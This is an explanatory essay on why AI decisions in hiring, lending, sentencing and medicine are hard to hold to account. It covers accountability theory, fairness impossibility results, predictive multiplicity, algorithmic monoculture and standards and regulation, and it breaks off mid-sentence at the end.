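# Why it is hard to hold AI decisions to account: different machines, unreadable algorithms and AI hidden in everyday software

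## What holding an AI decision to account requires

Employers, banks, courts, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, which prisoners to release and which treatments to recommend. Holding such a decision to account means that somebody has to explain it, somebody else can judge the explanation against a standard, and a bad explanation has consequences. As early as 1979, a slide from an IBM presentation warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reproduces the slide.

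Anyone who wants an organisation to answer for an AI decision faces three obstacles. AI systems differ so much that a standard written for one rarely fits another. The algorithm behind a decision (the sequence of computational steps that turns an input into an output) is often secret or unreadable. Much AI is also hidden in products that people bought for something else, such as telephone systems, spell checkers and office software.

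### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, traces it to England after the Norman conquest, when William I required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today, authorities answer to citizens instead. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and he thought the word had come to cover almost any good intention. He therefore proposed a narrow definition, which researchers on algorithms have since adopted.

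On that definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain to the forum what it did and justify it. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and its verdict can have consequences for the actor. The forum can be a court, a regulator, an audit office, a professional tribunal, a journalist or the person the decision affects.

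Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. Bovens uses the definition to exclude several things that look like accountability. A press release addressed to the public does not count, because no specific forum receives it. An explanation also does not count if the actor was free to withhold it or if nobody may question it.

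Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if none follows, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still win redress, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. An outside researcher who finds that a hiring model is biased similarly depends on someone with more power to act on the finding.

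The definition covers only settled practices, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) describes a factory that refuses to tell its neighbours which chemicals it releases into the water, because no law requires it to. If accountability depends on a shared belief in the obligation, the factory is not accountable, and nobody could ever defy accountability. Johnson therefore treats accountability as a practice that outsiders can help to create by demanding explanations before anyone accepts that they have a right to them. She thinks algorithmic accountability is still at that stage. This seems right for hiring, where the first dispute is often over whether the firm owes a rejected applicant anything.

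The actors that matter are the developer, who builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer, who uses it to decide about people. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports an argument by Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders that the system itself could be the actor, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it, even if it is not the sort of thing that deserves blame. This goes well beyond Bovens's definition, since a deleted model has not justified anything and the loss falls on its owner.

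### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Accountability, responsibility and liability are easier to tell apart as ideas than by name, because writers on AI use the words in incompatible ways. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), an overview of the field, places both responsibility and liability under accountability, while some of the philosophers Lechterman discusses make accountability a part of responsibility.

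Responsibility ties a person to an act and its results, so that praise or blame is fitting. It can exist with reduced accountability. Lechterman gives the example of a victim of long psychological trauma who is responsible for a crime but whom it would be unfair to blame in full. People can also be accountable for acts that they bear less responsibility for. Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 study of computerised societies started much of this debate, held that people can owe an account for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did. This applies to an employer that has never seen the code of its hiring software.

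Liability is narrower than accountability, which applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Nissenbaum's view that liability means looking for someone to blame and to pay for the damage after the event, and that finding that person releases everyone else from responsibility. If a firm settles a job applicant's claim without admitting anything, it has dealt with its liability, but the applicant still does not know why she was rejected.

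Transparency means that relevant information is available. Bovens calls it a prerequisite for accountability but not enough on its own, because it does not ensure that any particular forum scrutinises the information. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, report the same conclusion about explainability. According to Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, people first need to learn that an automated system exists and then to understand what they learn about it, but neither demand has force unless someone answers for failing to meet it.

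Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. A rejected applicant needs the mechanism, but a company that describes itself as accountable may well mean the virtue.

### A telephone interview

Suppose an applicant for an office job answers questions in a telephone interview. A speech recogniser that came with the firm's telephone system transcribes her answers. A language tool scores the wording of the transcript out of ten. A ranking model combines that score with her years of experience and places her nineteenth out of sixty applicants. The recruiter sees only the rank, invites the first ten and sends everyone else a polite refusal.

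Firms and researchers already use or test parts of this chain. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Those interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. But human recruiters evaluated the interviews before deciding, so the result does not carry over to a recruiter who sees only a rank. In *Beyond the Resumé* (2026), Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin automate more of the process with an AI interviewer that revises its estimate of each applicant's abilities against a written rubric as the answers come in. They evaluated it on simulated interviews.

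The ranking step could use a rule-based program. A programmer writes the rules by hand, such as "reject anyone without a driving licence" or "add one point for each year of experience", so anyone who can read the code can explain why an applicant failed.

A trained model is built differently. The developer collects training data, which are examples for the model to learn from, often labeled with the right answer. Johnson gives the classic case of pictures of cats and other things, labeled to show which are cats. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as the procedure can get them. For a hiring model, the examples might be past applicants, and the labels might record whom the firm hired.

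Suppose that the invented ranking model is about as simple as a trained model can be:

score = *w*₁ × wording + *w*₂ × years of experience

and that training settled on *w*₁ = 0.7 and *w*₂ = 0.3. An applicant with a wording score of 8 and five years of experience gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. Now let the speech recogniser mishear a few words, so that the language tool gives her 6 instead of 8. Her total drops to 5.7. If the applicant in tenth place has 6.5, the misheard words have cost her the job interview. No person picked the figure 0.7 either. It is the value that best reproduced the firm's earlier choices, whatever those were worth.

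Two weights are easy to read, but the language tool in the example is a large language model, which has billions. Such a model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write or grade. No single weight in it amounts to a rule like "mark down hesitant speakers".

Language models that rate job interview answers can mark down hesitant speakers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a test in which language models acted as hiring managers, and every model showed bias against hedging, which means softening a statement with phrases such as "I think". When answers left out articles such as "a" and "the", as many Korean and Eastern European learners of English do, about half the models showed no significant bias. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, produced a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵ on the missing articles, which all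 but rules out chance as the cause of the difference but does not measure the size of the penalty. Two employers who buy similar-looking tools may therefore treat the same speaker differently, and neither would learn this from the score.

A second AI system may not catch speech recognition errors. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025), the soft-skills assessment covered fluency, vocabulary and grammar, and another language model then graded it against the interview transcript. If the speech recogniser got a word wrong, a checker that uses the same transcript has nothing to compare that word with.

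### What the rejected applicant could find out

The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, breaks the work of accountability into establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards and being able to sanction. For an AI decision this comes to five requirements. The forum must:

1. know that a system took part;
2. have a standard to judge it by;
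3. be able to inspect what happened;
4. find the actor who answers for it;
5. have a sanction, or access to someone who does.

To hold an AI decision to account, people must first know that an AI system took part, which is less obvious than knowing that a minister gave a speech. The refusal that the applicant receives mentions no software, and the recruiter may think of the speech recogniser as a feature of the telephone. Embedded AI, an AI component inside a product bought for another purpose, therefore undermines accountability before any of the other requirements comes into play. Williams and colleagues distinguish information that an operator must provide unasked from information that an affected person must request. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, provides for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.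 But a firm that does not regard the transcript as part of an automated decision will not volunteer information about it, and an applicant who has never heard of the transcript has no reason to ask.

Even if she learns about all three components, she needs a standard to judge them by, and each kind of system needs a different one. For the speech recogniser, the sensible question is how many words it gets wrong, and whether it gets more wrong for people who speak as she does. For the language tool, it is whether the score has anything to do with the job. For the ranking model, it might be whether women or older applicants reach the top ten less often than others. A court can infer almost nothing about the other two systems from a good result on one of these tests. Lechterman argues that accountability cannot supply the missing standards by itself, since its main task is to verify compliance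 with principles that people have already settled. But he does not conclude that forums should wait, because formal mechanisms can still expose gross wrongdoing where norms are in dispute, and the accounts they produce can help regulators write better standards later.

Inspecting the decision requires the recording, the transcript, the wording score, the total, and the versions of the three systems that were running on the day. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if the records help an actor to give an account to a forum. If the firm has deleted the recording, nobody can compare it with the transcript, even with full access to the code. Opacity blocks inspection most directly, because the people judging an opaque system cannot see or understand the reasons for its decisions. The cause may be a trade secret, a lack of technical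 training or the number of weights.

Johnson warns against treating opacity as the whole problem, and the example supports her. A court that inspected the ranking model could easily read the numbers 0.7 and 0.3, but it would not find the misheard words. She also notes that people can test a system for bias without fully understanding it, although such tests are not foolproof.

It is also hard to settle who should answer for the rank. The recruiter can explain it only by pointing to the software. The telephone company, the maker of the language tool and the maker of the ranking model each supplied one step, and each may be able to show that its own product worked as sold. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. All three obstacles make it worse, because nobody thinks to ask the maker of a hidden component, the maker of a secret one can decline to reply, and separate standards let each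 maker pass its own test. The law can partly solve the problem by naming in advance who must answer. Cooper and colleagues point out that this party may not have directly caused the harm, and may be chosen because it has the money to pay or the capacity to explain. Under that approach, the employer would have to answer for the whole chain and recover what it could from its suppliers.

Despite the three obstacles, a court can still award damages or order the firm to hear the applicant again, where the law gives it that power. Other forums often have less power to impose sanctions, and for that reason Bovens doubts that public panels and interest groups are full accountability mechanisms. But the obstacles do affect who is sanctioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which people with little or no control over a system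 take the blame for it because they were closest to it when it failed. In the telephone example, that would be the recruiter, who had a ranked list of sixty names and no way of telling that one of them was in the wrong place.

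## Why one test does not fit all AI systems

To check the telephone interview, a court would need at least three tests, because its speech recogniser, language tool and ranking model fail in different ways. Even among systems of the same kind, a fairness rule that a model can meet in one population may be mathematically impossible to meet in another. Several models can also pass the same accuracy test and still give the same applicant different results.

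### Five kinds of system

A points scorecard, the simplest of the systems that organisations use to make decisions about people, gives whole-number points for facts about a person, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural classifier passes the input through layers of weights and produces a probability for each category, such as "suitable" and "unsuitable". A language model produces text. A tool-using agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and use the result to choose the next step.

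| System | Output | Repeatability | Rate of change | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points scorecard | A total and a class, such as "high risk" | Same facts, same total | Slow: someone has to revise the points | A wrong class, or a wrong fact on the form |
| Tree ensemble | A probability or a class | Same input, same output from the same version | At each retraining | A wrong class, or a probability that is too high or too low |
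| Neural classifier | A probability for each category | Nearly exact from the same version | At each retraining | A wrong class, including confident answers on inputs unlike the training data |
| Language model | Text, which may contain a score or a choice | Can vary between runs and with the order of the options | With each new version and each edit to its instructions | A false statement, or a score that the material does not support |
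| Tool-using agent | A series of actions | Low, because outside pages and data change too | Whenever the model, a tool or an outside source changes | A harmful or unauthorised step, even if the final result is right |

Repeatability matters because a forum usually looks at a decision long after it was made. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor whose models score job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The same model always gives the same gameplay the same score, so the researchers could ask pymetrics how 495 of its models would have scored 1,000 past applicants. They got results for only 939 of them because the vendor had changed its infrastructure over the years.

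A single rerun of a language model proves little. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models to choose which of two candidates to call for an interview. They put every question to each model 20 times, ten times with each candidate listed first, because the order can sway the answer. The result for each candidate is a rate, such as 13 out of 20. An employer that asks once sees only a single answer, not the rate, and an auditor who repeats the question once may get the other answer even if nobody did anything wrong.

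Updates raise a similar difficulty. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that researchers call the differences between an updated model's predictions and its predecessor's "predictive churn". If churn is high, auditors can learn little about this year's version from an audit of last year's. Infrequent updates are also a problem. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. It often lacks up-to-date training data because staff label past outcomes irregularly.

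How well RisCanvi performs also depends on which errors are counted. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. It classified 71.5% of them correctly, but a program that called everybody low risk would have been right about 71%, because only 29% reoffended. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who did reoffend.

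Singh and Castillo therefore also used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model gets right. On that measure RisCanvi reached 55%, a new points scorecard 70% and a tree ensemble 71%. The tree ensemble was barely more accurate than the scorecard in this case, so a prison service could choose the scorecard, which its staff can read. This result doesn't generalize to speech or free text, where nobody can write down a short list of facts to give points for.

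### Why one fairness rule cannot hold everywhere

Even for one kind of system, an auditor who wants a single number to show whether it treats two groups fairly has several reasonable measures to choose from. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a model generally cannot satisfy them all at once.

Her case was COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the data. The two measures are tied together by an identity:

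FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols mean the following:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model labels high risk.

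The identity follows from counting. Of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the model correctly labels *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

Now take a model with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. At a base rate of 0.5 the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. At a base rate of 0.2 it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Counts for 1,000 people in each group confirm this:

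| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk labels among them | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| High-risk labels among them | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the model misses the same share of reoffenders in each. The developer could instead raise the false positive rate in group B to 20%, but the model would then wrongly label 160 people there as high-risk, and only half of the group's high-risk labels would be correct. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

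In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive value and false negative rate are equal across the two groups, the identity shows that this difference in base rates alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The model also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap. The gap can still cause harm, and the base rates depend on whom the police arrest. But no adjustment could have closed the gap while the high-risk label stayed equally reliable in both groups and the base rates differed.

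Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. According to Chouldechova, they found that when a score is calibrated, two groups cannot have both the same average score among reoffenders and the same average score among non-reoffenders.

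A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* that of reoffenders. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals the base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the score is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1).

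One reply to these results is that the choice of measure is a policy decision that people can argue about openly. Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and her analysis shows what such an argument could be about. If a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, people in the example above who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.4 extra years in group A and 0.1 in group B. If the label instead brings a place on a support programme, the same false positives do little harm. Chouldechova also cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, and data cannot settle which figure a court should use.

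The reply seems right, but it works only if the deployer names its measure, and the reason for it, before the results are in. Otherwise the deployer can compute every measure and publish the one it passes. The choice of measure also depends on the field. Chouldechova thinks that equal selection rates suit employment and admissions, where the law may require them, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime.

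Even when people agree on a measure, they must still decide what to apply it to. Across all pymetrics applications, Black applicants were selected at 90% of the rate of white applicants, above the 80% threshold below which American regulators start to worry. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 80% by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model can also pass a test of outcomes by favouring a group on one feature and penalising it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals.

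### When equally good models disagree about one person

The fairness measures compare groups, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know whether her own result was sound, and she cannot learn that from a good average.

The ranking model in the telephone interview gave wording a weight of 0.7 and experience a weight of 0.3. An applicant with a wording score of 8 and five years of experience therefore gets 7.1 and beats a rival with a 6 and eight years, who gets 6.6. Suppose that equal weights of 0.5 would have reproduced the firm's earlier choices just as well. With those weights, she gets 6.5 and loses to the rival, who gets 7.0. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which several models have nearly equal accuracy but give different answers for the same person.

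Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure predictive multiplicity. They start from the most accurate model they can find. Its competing models are all models of the same type whose error rate is at most a little higher, say by one percentage point.

- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model.
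- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the deployer swapped its model for a single competing one.

A small example of theirs shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. It divides 100 people into four groups of 25, one for each combination of answers to two yes-or-no features. The people with exactly one "yes" turn out well and the others do not. A model that adds up weights cannot express "exactly one", so at best it gets one group wrong. Four models each get a different group wrong, and all of them are 75% accurate. Any two disagree on 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But everybody is in a group that one of the four models gets wrong, so ambiguity is 100%.

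On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Across eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The baseline model labelled one defendant a likely reoffender, but another model with the same error rates (32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on new data) gave that defendant the opposite label.

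Ambiguity also affects some groups more than others. In predicting violent crime, it was 73% for African-American defendants and 37% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures from labels to risk scores. For the risk of rearrest, it put ambiguity at 39% for African-American, 49% for white and 98% for Hispanic defendants. It also found that the figures vary considerably with the performance measure used to define "nearly as good". Which group is most affected therefore depends on the task and the auditor's choices.

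When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate, plus the tolerance. For COMPAS, the limit is 2 × 32.7% + 1%, or about 66%. More accurate models leave less room for disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which trained 1,500 medical models, found fewer arbitrary predictions when larger models improved accuracy. Combining several models and letting them abstain when they disagreed also reduced arbitrary predictions.

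The 44% may still overstate the disagreement, because ambiguity counts a person even if only one model out of thousands disagrees about her. Singh and Castillo instead measured how often two randomly picked models agree on a randomly chosen person in the Catalan prison data. Among 78 scorecards with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, two scorecards agreed 91% of the time. The scorecards gave quite different points to the same facts, yet about 70% of the people got the same label from all of them. The conflicts mostly concerned people close to the threshold.

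The high agreement among the 78 scorecards is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, a time-limited search found these scorecards, and it may have missed others that disagree more. Marx and colleagues also saw far less conflict when they collected competing models with ordinary software, finding an ambiguity of 10% on the COMPAS data, compared with 44% using the exhaustive method. Second, models can agree on a wrong prediction. Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to the models' largely overlapping errors, so every model is wrong about some of the people who receive a unanimous label.

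A deployer that refuses someone can say that its model was as accurate as any it found and that it ran correctly. If an equally accurate model would have accepted her, the deployer cannot say that the evidence required a refusal, and any explanation it gives her describes only one of several models. It can still have a good reason for the refusal, but that reason must be something other than the model's accuracy. Marx and colleagues want deployers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as error rates, and think people in the ambiguous group should be able to contest their results.

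They leave open how to resolve the conflicts. Singh and Castillo borrow the criminal law rule that doubt favours the defendant, and give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the near-equal models assigns. Compared with a single scorecard, this cut the false positive rate on the 2019 releases from 43% to 28%, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 70%. It also raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%, a trade-off that someone has to defend to the public. The rule seems harder to apply to hiring, since giving every applicant her best score does not create more interviews.

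A person who reads the score may overrule it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in selective college admissions, shows how a deployer could check whether the choice of model still affects decisions. The study randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw, so any resulting difference in admissions could be traced to that choice.

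### When everyone uses the same few models

Predictive multiplicity concerns differences between models, but other researchers worry that models are too similar. If every employer buys the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere. This is usually called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Bommasani, Creel and others, showed for several kinds of machine learning that shared components in training can lead to the same outcomes for the same people.

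Bommasani and colleagues looked for this in real hiring, using pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. However many positions people applied to, the share who got only negative recommendations was higher than it would have been if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the pattern of refusals fitted independent decisions. The two datasets differ in the jobs and the stage of hiring, so the contrast is only suggestive.

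Each of the 939 applicants in the simulation got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. An applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Employers who buy language models from different companies may not get independent second opinions, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different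 companies. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly picked language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models to be more varied.

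Bone and colleagues tested newer models and tried to find out where the similarity comes from. They compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a system that continues text into one that follows instructions. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

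Most of that rise came from similarities in how the models judged skills, degrees and job titles, which are roughly what an employer pays for. But post-training also made the models less favourable to older people. The excluded share was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. These percentages will not carry over to a real labour market, because the models always had to choose between two short, invented profiles. The age penalty is more informative, since eight of the ten models, each from a different provider, moved in the same direction.

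### Does a shared model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Imagine two firms with one job each, and three candidates. If both firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, so being rejected by the first firm does not mean being rejected by both. One person ends up without a job, as would also happen if the firms used different rankings. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes who is left out but not how many. It is also not clear that a shared model is more likely to leave out a whole social group, since several moderately different rankings can do that too.

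The argument depends on the number of places being fixed. That is a fair assumption for jobs but less so for loans, because a bank can refuse everybody below a threshold and keep its money. The argument also concerns totals rather than individuals. A person refused by ten employers will probably conclude that ten organisations assessed her and found her unsuitable, and an eleventh employer might conclude the same, when in fact one vendor's models judged her on a single set of games. This seems a problem for accountability even if the unemployment rate is unaffected, because the refusals only look like independent evidence.

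Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously, based on a model Raghavan published with Jon Kleinberg in 2021. In the model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own ranking method or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. Under plausible assumptions, each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does, but when both use it, the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own methods. Independent rankings bring more information to the market, and their errors partly cancel. A single system that averages many different models could recover this benefit, but Hedden and Raghavan think it is unclear whether firms could build one in practice.

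### When diversity protects people and when it hides the decision

Having several models harms accountability most when they are all within a single organisation. If an employer keeps several near-equal models and picks one after seeing the results, it can justify either answer for anyone the models disagree about. The remedy is to choose the model and its version in advance and record which one produced each score. The lowest-risk rule for prisoners remains accountable even though it uses many models, because each person's result still comes from one scorecard that a lawyer can read. An average of 78 scorecards would be harder to explain, and a random choice among them would be harder to defend to someone who got a worse score because of it.

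Discrimination is harder to trace when organisations use different models. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if one shared model decides, an investigator can tie the outcome directly to its ranking. With many models, the outcome also depends on which firm hired first and whom the others had already taken. A shared model also leaves only one system to inspect and repair, although a fault in it affects everybody until someone finds it.

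Diversity among models gives the person affected a second chance, but only if the next decision-maker is free to decide differently and its model makes different mistakes. Somebody turned down for a job or a flat can usually try elsewhere. A prisoner has only one prison service, and a benefit claimant usually has only one agency, so variety among organisations does not help them. Their protection has to come from comparing models within the organisation that decides.

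No single firm can tell whether models make different mistakes, because it sees only its own refusals. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run standard audits that measure how similar the biases of different firms' models are. Using one language model to check another is a weak substitute. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was stronger for models from the same company.

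## How standards bodies and regulators deal with different kinds of system

No single test suits every AI system, so standards bodies and regulators have had to decide what to check. Some certify how an organisation manages its AI, whatever the AI does. Others leave each sector to write its own tests, or sort systems by risk and attach technical standards to the higher-risk ones. New York City chose to regulate AI used in hiring and required a single metric for it. Each approach would treat the telephone interview differently.

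### Certifying the organisation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, in December 2023. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt it. The organisation writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, and assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It chooses controls from an annex and gives reasons for any it leaves out. It also audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks the documents, interviews staff and issues a certificate if the process meets the standard.

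One certificate can cover both a points scorecard and a tool-using agent, because the certifier does not measure how well either of them works. If the maker of the speech recogniser finds that the system makes twice as many errors with some accents, and records this and why it accepts the difference, it could well keep its certificate. The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer has to read the scope.

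Certification helps a rejected applicant only indirectly. A certified firm is more likely to know which version of the software was running on the day of the decision and who was in charge of it, and a court needs both facts. But the firm has no error rate to be judged against unless it set one itself.

### Letting each sector write the tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a sector regulator, reviews AI medical devices before they go on sale, by one of three routes. Under the 510(k) route, the developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). About 76%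 of them were in radiology, where a reviewer can compare the software's reading of a scan with a confirmed diagnosis.

The FDA also has a process for updates, which can make an earlier audit unreliable. In a Predetermined Change Control Plan, the developer describes in advance what it will change and how it will test the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release those updates without a new application.

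Rost rated six ways of governing AI against Bovens's three stages of accountability. He called the FDA's accountability strong because developers must supply information, committees question it in public and the agency can recall a device. He called the accountability of sentencing tools such as COMPAS strained because no forum makes the developer justify its errors, even though these tools are simpler. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest that a forum with powers matters more than a simple model. However, the FDA had authorised no generative AI device when Rost wrote, so it has mostly applied its methods to narrow systems whose answers a reviewer can mark right or wrong.

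In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, took a similar approach in their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money through a wrong or misused model. Under the guidance, people who did not build a model examine the theory and data behind it, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Credit models suit these checks because borrowers either repay or do not. However, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the comparison misses wrongful refusals. The guidance was also meant to protect banks from losses, and under it they answer to their supervisors, not to the applicants they refuse.

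No comparable agency approves hiring software before an American employer buys it, and a speech recogniser that comes with a telephone system does not belong to any particular sector.

### Sorting systems by risk

The European Union's AI Act covers all sectors and sorts systems mainly by what they are for. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and places few requirements on the rest. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It can also be high-risk because its developer, whom the Act calls the provider, intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, access to essential services or law enforcement, though some minor tasks are exempt.

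The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines also cover chains of systems. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The three components of the telephone interview would then probably count as a single high-risk hiring system, even though different companies made them.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An engineer cannot test for "appropriate", so the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that set out the requirements in detail. If a developer follows one, authorities assume that it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A developer may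 instead prove compliance some other way.

A harmonised standard normally comes about in five steps:

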